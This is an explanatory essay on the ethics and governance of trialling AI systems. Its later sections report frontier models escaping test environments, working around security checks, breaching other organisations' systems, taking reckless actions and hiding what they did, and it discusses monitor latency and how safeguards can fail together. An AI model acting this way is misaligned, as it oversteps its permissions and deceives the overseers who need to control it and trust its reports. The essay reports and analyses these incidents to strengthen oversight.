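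The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after it had ended. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they apologised for breaking the rules but said that the topic's importance justified it, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

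American rules on waiving consent did not apply to this Swiss study, but they help show what went wrong. The risk was probably more than minimal, because a survivor of sexual assault could have ended up confiding in an AI posing as another survivor. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, said the forum could also be harmed, since people may stop debating there if they cannot trust that the others are human. On feasibility, labelling each comment as AI-written would have ruined the experiment, but asking the moderators first would have done so only if they refused, and a likely refusal does not justify failing to ask. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who approach it in advance.

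Later work casts more doubt on the claim that hidden persuasion can be studied only on people who have not signed up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot built for the study. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had a single openly persuasive conversation. So people can agree to take part in a study without learning the detail that would spoil it. This does not fully answer the Zurich team's question, because the participants were paid and knew they were talking to an AI, and they might react differently to a stranger who claims to share their trauma.

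The Zurich study also produced little knowledge in return for its risks. The results stayed unpublished, and the released comments do not identify which model or method produced each one. Pursuit points out that the design did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

### Studies too small to answer their question

In bioethics, scientific validity is an ethical requirement as well as a technical one, because a study that cannot answer its question has no benefit to justify the risk to its participants. Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent saves time, and lends it to eight employees for a week. Such a small study has little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), so ordinary differences in workload will probably hide any time saved. Yet if each employee corresponds with 50 different outsiders, the agent will have read the mail of 400 people outside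 the company.

But researchers often need a small study before they can design a good large one. The accepted solution is to give the small study a question it can answer. In research ethics, a pilot study is a small-scale version of all or part of a planned larger study, and it should test whether the larger study would work. (First trials of a drug in people are similarly limited, since they mostly test safety and dose.) The main guideline is an extension of CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials in medicine. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) applies the extension to any randomised study that tries out a future definitive trial on a smaller scale, whatever the study is called. Under its checklist, researchers should report the criteria they set in advance for deciding whether to proceed to the main trial, according to *A randomised feasibility trial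 of an employer-based intervention*.

For the email agent, a pilot study with eight employees could show how many outsiders open the notice about the trial, how many object, and whether staff record the agent's mistakes reliably. The company might decide beforehand to go ahead if at least 80% of outsiders open the notice and staff record at least 90% of the mistakes that a later check finds. If the figures fall slightly short, it would redesign the notice or the log and try again. If only a third of outsiders open the notice, it would drop the plan. Eight employees are enough to reveal a problem of that size, so the 400 outsiders' participation would be useful.

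Many published pilot studies in medicine have not met this standard. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* summarises earlier reviews, which found too much testing of whether the treatment worked, no clear feasibility aims and no statement that the study was meant to inform a later one. Some researchers seem to have used the word "pilot" because the sample was small or came from one centre, with no clear intention of running a main study. Eldridge, Bond and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the reporting of randomised pilot and feasibility studies*, likewise judged that reporting remained poor despite several papers recommending improvements. These findings describe the problem the CONSORT extension was written to fix, so they cannot show whether it helped. Companies seldom publish their pilots, so outsiders can rarely audit them in the same way.

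London's Metropolitan Police described full operations using live facial recognition as "trials". It ran ten of them between 2016 and 2019, using cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could assess 42 of the system's matches and could confirm only eight as correct. Officers stopped 22 people, 14 of whom the system had misidentified.

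The police preferred a different figure, about one false alert for every thousand faces scanned. Both figures can be accurate, since nearly everyone who walks past a camera produces no alert. But the share of alerts that are wrong matters more to someone an officer has just stopped.

Fussey and Murray mainly criticized the trials' design. The police had a plan for measuring the cameras' technical accuracy but no clear plan for learning whether they were useful in policing, all while making real arrests. Signs and leaflets told passers-by about the cameras but did not obtain their consent, and avoiding the cameras could attract suspicion. In Romford, officers stopped a man who had covered his face and fined him £90 after an argument. Fussey and Murray thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful. The police moved to regular operational use in early 2020.

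A test with volunteers on a mock watchlist could have measured how well the cameras recognised faces without officers stopping anyone. Finding out how officers respond to a real alert eventually requires real use, with the safeguards that real use needs, including a clear legal basis and a remedy for people who are wrongly stopped. The email agent also needs such safeguards once it answers real customers, because calling the exercise a trial does not reduce the effects on them.

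### Reviewing harm to society

Ethics review boards look mainly at harm to the people in a study. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the research. A board could therefore approve the email trial without asking what would happen to office jobs, or to trust in written messages, if every company adopted such an agent.

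Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap for AI research. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Researchers applying for a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI include a short statement of their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and how they plan to reduce them. The institute first chooses proposals on scientific merit. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, history and philosophy then reads the statements, raises risks the researchers missed and may ask for changes, sometimes over several rounds. The institute releases the money only when the review is complete.

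The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. It sent all the large ones and 29% of the smaller ones back for at least one round of discussion. In a later survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds by November 2024. The most common risks were bias, in 80% of projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%.

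One proposal from that submission shows what the discussion can add. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While filling in the statement, they realised that somebody could use it to design poisons, so they offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor its use. The panel thought this too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

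At Stanford, people from other fields read applicants' answers about risks and could hold up funding, which probably achieved more than a form alone would have. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a funder that explicitly asked applicants about risks. Most applicants named fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society.

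Whether the review prevents harm is unknown. Very Good Science's *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), notes from a group discussion of the scheme, records the objection that the evaluation measured how participants felt, not what happened as a result. Researchers also have some reason to be polite about a panel that controls their funding, though Bernstein and colleagues used outside interviewers to reduce this problem. The group's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people whom the research might affect had no part in the decisions. The panel found that 26% of projects left affected communities out of their design or use.

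A company could copy the scheme by withholding computing time or a launch date until a panel has finished its review. The panel would need members who do not report to the executive who wants to launch.

### Conditions for an agent that writes to strangers

A review panel still needs standards to apply. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) offers standards that do not depend on consent from everyone affected. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks, and he treats introducing it into society as an experiment.

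He gives several reasons why individual consent works less well here than in medicine. Those who introduce a technology often cannot identify everyone it will affect. Requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. And the information a sensible person would want before agreeing may not exist yet. He therefore derives sixteen conditions from the principles behind medical research codes.

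| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
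| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or, where that is impossible, compensate for it |

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, not as an item on a checklist, and he says experience may show that some conditions need revising. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, on the grounds that people there also learn a technology's risks only gradually after it arrives.

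The main difficulty in informing outsiders about the email agent is reaching them before it reads their messages. A line at the bottom of its first reply would come too late. The company could have its mail server check each sender's address before the agent sees anything. If the sender had not yet had the notice, the message would go to a person, and the sender would receive the notice with a simple way to opt out. The agent would handle later messages only if the sender had not objected within, say, a week. Silence is weaker than consent because some people may never open the notice. If 40% of the 10,000 outsiders don't, 4,000 people will be in the trial without knowing it, so the company needs the other conditions as well.

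Withdrawal must also affect the data the company has already collected. The company can easily delete a customer's messages, but if it fine-tunes the agent every night on the day's mail, traces of those messages may remain in the model. To avoid this, the company could keep outsiders' mail out of training, or wait to train on it until the time for objections has passed.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy, since somebody has to look at messages to find out whether the agent is sending them to the wrong people. The company can reduce the intrusion by logging recipients and attachments automatically and letting a few named reviewers open a message only after an alert. A notice isn't enough to protect vulnerable people, so mailboxes that often receive messages about medical or legal problems should stay outside the trial until the agent has a good record elsewhere. The company should also decide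 beforehand what compensation it will pay if the agent sends a confidential letter to a stranger, since that can't be undone.

Approval by a democratically legitimate body is the hardest condition for a company to meet. A parliament will not vote on an email pilot, and the company's own board represents its shareholders. The closest substitute may be a panel of customers with the power to change or stop the trial. Van de Poel discusses an earlier proposal of this kind, in which a group of people with similar interests consents on behalf of the rest. He points out that requiring unanimity would again let one person veto the experiment, while a majority vote is not really consent. He accepts collective approval anyway and relies on other rights to protect the minority, who can withdraw, influence the experiment and expect fair treatment. A customer panel would be less legitimate than a public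 body, but it could at least have told the company which messages people do not want a machine to read.

### Whether review is too slow

Developers object that review takes weeks or months while models change daily, and that a board may focus on consent forms and miss the larger danger. Delay can also do harm. If an AI system might warn nurses of sepsis a few hours earlier, each month of review leaves patients without that possible benefit. Delaying an email agent does much less harm, because its users can keep writing their own replies.

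Ethics review is slow partly because of how boards organise their work. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* recommends building on the more flexible and responsive approaches that research ethics committees developed during the pandemic. If a company retrains an agent every night, a board could approve limits, such as which tools the agent may use and whom it may write to, and require a new application only when the company wants to go beyond them. Researchers may also mind review less than expected. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein says he had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised by how willing researchers were to return. But they were academics seeking grants, and a company racing a competitor to market may be less patient.

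Critics are right that American review boards miss harm to society, but a separate review like Stanford's can consider it. This means more work for everyone, which is hard to justify for a trial that affects only a dozen volunteers. The email agent reaches thousands of outsiders and could soon reach millions, which easily justifies a few days of a panel's time.

If either kind of review happens only at the start, it will miss later changes to the study. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that prior approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and propose a second review after the research. A board would then compare what the researchers did with what it had approved. At Zurich, such a comparison could have revealed the unapproved switch to personalised replies, but only after the accounts had posted them.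 A trial that keeps changing therefore also needs checks while it runs, by someone with the authority to stop it.

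## Deciding whether a new model may be used inside the company

An ethics panel can judge whether a company is fair to the people its agent emails. It is less suited to judging whether the model behind the agent might damage the company's own systems or break out of them. A company that trains its own models faces that question each time a new one is nearly ready and staff want to try it at once. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how it had handled a powerful new model. Each company tested its model before staff used it but learned of the worst failures afterwards.

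### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Early in 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a language model far more capable than its earlier ones. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, explains that early signs in training made the company worry about damage to its internal infrastructure. Anthropic therefore set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to review a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before using the model widely inside the company.

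The company held off using the model as an agent while researchers ran several checks in parallel and combined the results into one recommendation. The company's leadership made the decision. The review found no coherent misaligned goals, meaning no sign that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own. Staff received the first early version on 24 February.

Staff will put up with a review that takes a fixed single day, whereas an open-ended wait tends to lead to exceptions. Ending the review with a single recommendation also makes it harder for an eager manager to quote only the encouraging results.

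Even so, Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring the model in use. It describes rare but reckless actions by early internal versions, and says it found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally. It also documents the model covering up its actions, once after working around a permission and once after getting access to the correct answer to its task.

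The reckless actions are consistent with the review's finding. A model with no secret aims can still delete something important because that is the quickest way to finish a user's task. Such a model may pass a review that looks mainly for hidden plans.

A one-day review is likely to miss some dangerous behaviour. If a model does something reckless once in many thousands of tasks, a day's testing may never show it. Test tasks also seldom reproduce the permissions and half-finished projects found in a real office. A model may also recognise that it could be under test, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can make it behave better in the test than at work. Anthropic tried to measure this awareness even when the model did not state it.

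Running more tests at once does not show how a model behaves on longer tasks. A hundred copies running for 24 hours do 2,400 hours of work in total, but none completes a task that takes two days. If the model starts to lose track of its instructions after 30 hours, the company will not find out during the review.

The review also covered only the first early version of the model. Anthropic kept training it, and most of the results in the system card come from the final version rather than the earlier ones staff were using. A company that wants its review to protect its own systems has to repeat at least the main checks whenever staff get a new version.

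Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, but rates the overall risk from misalignment as higher than for earlier models, though still very low. Risk can rise even as alignment improves, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but each lapse does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as high. A company that approved every new model that scored better on alignment than the old one would approve such a model despite the higher risk.

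### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI let staff resume using the long-running model described earlier only after building new tests and safeguards. Two of the model's failures show why the original tests had missed them.

In the first case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its test environment and then submitted its entry. Earlier models had given up at the barrier, so people designing tests around those models had little reason to allow an hour of further attempts.

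OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The result was harmless, perhaps even useful. If the model had posted a customer's data instead, closing the submission would not have undone the harm.

In the second case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and openly described doing so, both to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved.

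OpenAI's new monitor follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This leaves part of the decision with the person who most wants the job finished, so a second person should review at least the serious alarms. OpenAI also found that its models' recall of instructions got worse during long sessions. Training to improve recall kept the models aligned for longer.

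OpenAI used a replay to check the new safeguards, but a replay without misconduct does not prove that a safeguard worked. A model's behaviour is partly random, so it might not attempt the same misconduct again. Some of the missed actions that OpenAI rated as low severity are not reassuring either. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command that could have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first. These ratings seem to depend partly on the outcome, not only on what the model tried to do. The attempt matters more when deciding whether to allow internal use, because the next one may succeed.

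The escapes came to light largely because the model left its test environment to report that it had finished its work. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that if the model had also left for other reasons, OpenAI might not have found out.

### Tests that reached other organisations

Anthropic, through its review, and OpenAI, through limited access, both treated the start of staff use as the dangerous moment. But in the summer 2026 incidents, models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during testing, before any such control applied.

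In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

Tests of the most harm a model can do are risky because they have to remove the refusals that would normally restrain it, which leaves containment and monitoring as the main protection. The more capable the model, the more the test depends on containment that the model may be able to breach. A developer therefore needs an approval step before such tests as well as one before staff use the model.

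According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. That ranking was reasonable if closed tests stay isolated, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that they may not.

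Another episode shows how much the public can depend on outsiders to notice what a developer has not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

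On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, along with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The reports give other developers failures to test for, which they could not easily learn from general assurances. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish under it. The legal duties to report are narrow, as explained earlier, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the six reports cover most of what went wrong or only a small part.

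### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work at least four times in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI paused | What prompted the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to the long-running model | Unwanted actions that its tests had missed |
| Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The break-in |
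| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The break-in, and early evidence about the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. For modern agents, these tasks often involve running code and using tools, so a model can do damage before its training is complete. When OpenAI announced the August pause, it was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

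All four pauses followed a failure, but the August pause was also preventive, because it responded to what Astra might be able to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. A threshold like this restricts research itself. It is useful only if the company measures the ability early enough, and acts on preliminary evidence as OpenAI did here.

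OpenAI also dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a launch that has already been scheduled, but it leaves open whether staff should keep using the model. The same faults could matter more inside the company, where a model can reach source code and internal systems.

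The rules OpenAI published in November require a review before release, in addition to the review before staff use described earlier. During research, frontier training now runs without live internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, so models are not left running unsupervised.

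The 35 seconds cover only the last step. Under the targets that OpenAI announced in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up something worrying. They then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they cannot. In the slowest case within those targets, the time to a stop is

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes.

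The long-running model took about an hour to escape the test environment. Human review could come too late to stop an escape that fast, so the automatic stop is an important addition. But automatic stops also interrupt harmless work that the detector flags by mistake.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said that stronger isolation had delayed its research. A smaller developer, or one that believes a rival is about to overtake it, may not accept these burdens unless somebody requires it to.

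At both companies, the people who make the final decision have reasons to want the model in use. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". This wording is less firm than the November rules, and it allows a check before staff use without requiring one. To make such a check hard to weaken, a company should write down what result would keep the model from its staff before it sees any results, and record the reasons whenever leaders overrule a recommendation.

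### What a safety case would contain

A safety case is meant to record the reasons for a decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from other industries in which failures can kill. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment, so a safety case can also inform a decision about internal use.

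OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of past misalignment. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is harder to analyse than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

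The following outline shows what the main parts might look like for a training run and for the month-long trial of the email agent.

| Part | Training run | Staff use of the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not affect any system outside the training computers | The agent will not send confidential material to outsiders or destroy files that staff need |
| Scope | This model, these tools and this length of run | This version, 200 employees, one month, drafting but not sending |
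| Argument | The model cannot reach other systems, and monitors would catch an attempt in time | A person reads each draft before sending it, and backups can restore any deleted file |
| Evidence | Skilled attackers fail to break the containment; monitors catch staged attempts | Staff notice errors planted in drafts; the company restores files successfully in a rehearsal |
| Main doubt | The model may find a route that nobody tested | Staff may stop reading drafts carefully after the first week |
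| When the case lapses | New tools, a marked rise in ability or an unexplained incident | New permissions, further training or an unexplained incident |

Ordinary test reports tend to leave out the argument. For Mythos Preview, the argument might be that the model has no coherent misaligned goals and is therefore safe to connect to internal infrastructure. Writing this down makes it easier to see the missing step, since a model without such goals can still cause damage while trying to do what its user wants. For OpenAI's long-running model, the gap would be that evidence from shorter tasks is used to support a claim about sessions that last for days.

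A safety case should also examine whether its safeguards can fail together. Suppose a containment barrier fails in 1% of serious escape attempts, and so does the monitor. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 attempt in 10,000. But suppose that a model able to break the barrier can often interfere with the monitor too, so that the monitor fails in 10% of the attempts that get through. Both then fail in

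1% × 10% = 0.1%

of attempts, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times as often. OpenAI's August requirements address this danger. They aim to ensure that compromising one piece of research work or one supporting service does not by itself open a way to the internet.

Such figures can add to the false sense of safety mentioned earlier. Nobody knows how often the monitor will fail on a new kind of model, and a developer under pressure may choose a reassuring estimate. A case is still easier to challenge than a leader's overall impression, if someone with the knowledge and freedom to challenge it can read it.

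### Assessors who work inside the company

Outside assessors could do this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the tasks of the four groups that OpenAI agreed to admit in November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will choose its own priorities within the agreed limits on access.

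Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The staff will investigate whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal deployment, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal them.

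Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help find and fix problems in training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may improve safety, but the public should not treat it as an independent check.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one outside assessment in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning, records of past training and tests, and safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing and office space.

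OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves each assessor, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and may say whether a removal affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report.

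The agreement's most important restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Outsiders most need an independent view of these models because they cannot test them. The committee will see the results, so the assessment can still influence a decision inside the company, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unflattering.

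Critics say these terms fall well short of what the company promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale and worked on the wiki investigation, objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. She says employees help assessors find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

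Her objection fits the two worked cases. Both companies learned about serious failures from everyday use, and an assessor who sees only test results and approved documents might miss an engineer's first complaint about vanished files. Giving assessors full access to staff messages would raise problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. A company could avoid most of these problems by setting up a way for staff to report model behaviour to assessors and promising not to punish those who use it.

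*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible when a report would show attackers an unfixed weakness, but it is a poor reason to delay news of model misbehavior that the company has already contained.

Assessors who visit for weeks or months cannot easily take part in an approval review that lasts a day. They can check afterwards whether the company set its criteria beforehand, whether the evidence supports the claim and whether leaders followed the recommendation. To influence the first day of staff use, an assessor would have to be on site permanently and have the right to see the evidence before the decision.

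### Whether internal use should come first

Developers argue that they have to use a model to find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the limits of each of its methods, including fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

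The two worked cases partly support this argument. Anthropic's one-day review cleared a model whose most worrying behaviour appeared in later use. OpenAI's tests missed failures that emerged once its long-running model had real work and enough time. But the developers chose to publish these cases, and companies would be less likely to publish a trial that caused damage and taught people little. The cases show that limited use can reveal important failures, but they don't show how often it does so or how many failures it misses.

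They also give developers a reason to narrow the gap before real use begins. OpenAI turned its incidents into new tests that it could run on the next model in a closed environment. A developer has a much weaker excuse if its staff discover the same kind of failure again when it could have tested for it.

Critics reply that internal use may pose the gravest risks, because a model can work on its successors and on the systems meant to control it while outsiders see nothing. Both cases support their complaint about secrecy, since the public learned of each decision too late to question it. Anthropic published its account on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. OpenAI described its long-running model's failures several weeks after it had started restoring access.

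Outside scrutiny can change what people know about how companies use AI internally. According to NPR, a recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development raised concern about how close leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. People could not have learned about this use from a company's figures on how its released chatbot behaves.

Requiring companies to release a model before they rely on it internally, as some critics propose, would let many more people look for its faults and prevent developers from keeping their most powerful models to themselves. But it would have been a bad rule for Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Releasing it in February would have given attackers that ability before defenders had time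 to fix the flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software.

Public users might not have found the failures that mattered most to Anthropic, because few would have connected the model to infrastructure like the company's. Releasing OpenAI's long-running model early would probably have exposed its faults sooner, but it would have done so on the computers of people who had no monitor watching whole sessions and no team ready to pause the work.

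The case for releasing a model early is stronger when its main danger comes from the privileged work it does inside the company and release would add little to what attackers can already do. Outsiders could then study the model's behaviour with little added risk of misuse. They would still need information about its internal use, because they would not see the tools and permissions that staff give it.

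A more modest rule would address much of the critics' concern in both cases. The developer would give its safety case to an outside assessor or a regulator before staff start using a new model widely, and soon afterwards it would publish a short statement of what it had allowed and why. Neither step requires releasing the model to the public or revealing how its safeguards work. An assessor who read the recommendation for Mythos Preview before 24 February could have asked what evidence the company had about long tasks and about damage done in pursuit of a user's own goals.

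## Limiting exposure, watching for harm and stopping

A company that has decided to let an AI system do real work must also decide how much work the system may do and what would end the trial. Utah settled many of these points in writing before the company Doctronic could use AI to renew patients' prescriptions, a job normally reserved for licensed professionals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

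### What each limit costs

| Limit | In the Utah trial | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Stages that end at 250 and 1,250 patients | Rare harms may not appear |
| Duration | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more | Slow harms may appear after the trial ends |
| Permitted actions | Renewals of listed drugs only, with no new prescriptions, changes of treatment or controlled drugs | The trial gives no evidence about harder decisions |
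| Amount at stake | At most 90 days' supply per renewal | Patients have to come back more often |
| Human approval | A doctor approves each renewal in the first stage | Doctors save little time, and the AI never acts alone |
| Reversibility | Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor before handing over the drug | Some patients wait longer |

Some of these limits leave the company with much less evidence than others. A cap on losses often limits harm while losing little evidence, because the system still acts by itself. For example, if the email agent may also order office supplies, up to $50 at a time, the company can watch how it chooses and will lose little on any one bad choice. But an agent that places 1,000 orders in a day could still spend $50,000, so the company also needs a cap on the daily total.

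Delaying an action also causes little disruption. If the mail server holds each outgoing message for ten minutes, an employee can recall a mistake, and the hold doesn't affect how the agent writes. Replies go out slightly later, and mistakes that nobody notices in time are still sent.

Human approval costs more, but it also produces useful evidence. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reviewers analyse every case where the doctor and the AI disagree and score its risk. In the second stage, doctors review each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, they check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

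The objection is reasonable for rare errors. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals in a month and gets ten of them badly wrong. A doctor who checks a random 5% has about a 60% chance of missing all ten (0.95^10). Doctors could instead keep checking every renewal of the riskier drugs on the list, such as the blood thinner apixaban, and sample the rest.

The unit used to define each stage also matters. The agreement has doctors approve renewals for the first 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) describes the requirement as covering the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The second version is much stricter, because the first 250 patients might include 200 with high blood pressure and none with Parkinson's disease, although the list covers drugs for both.

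A time limit forces somebody to decide whether the trial should continue. Neither Utah's limit nor the shorter one in the EU AI Act's *Article 60* is long enough for every harm to appear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without a proper assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A trial can end, with no harm recorded, before such a patient notices anything wrong.

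### The TGN1412 trial

Medical researchers learned from serious harm to volunteers that the order and timing of exposure matter as well as the total. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Animal tests had shown no detectable toxic effects.

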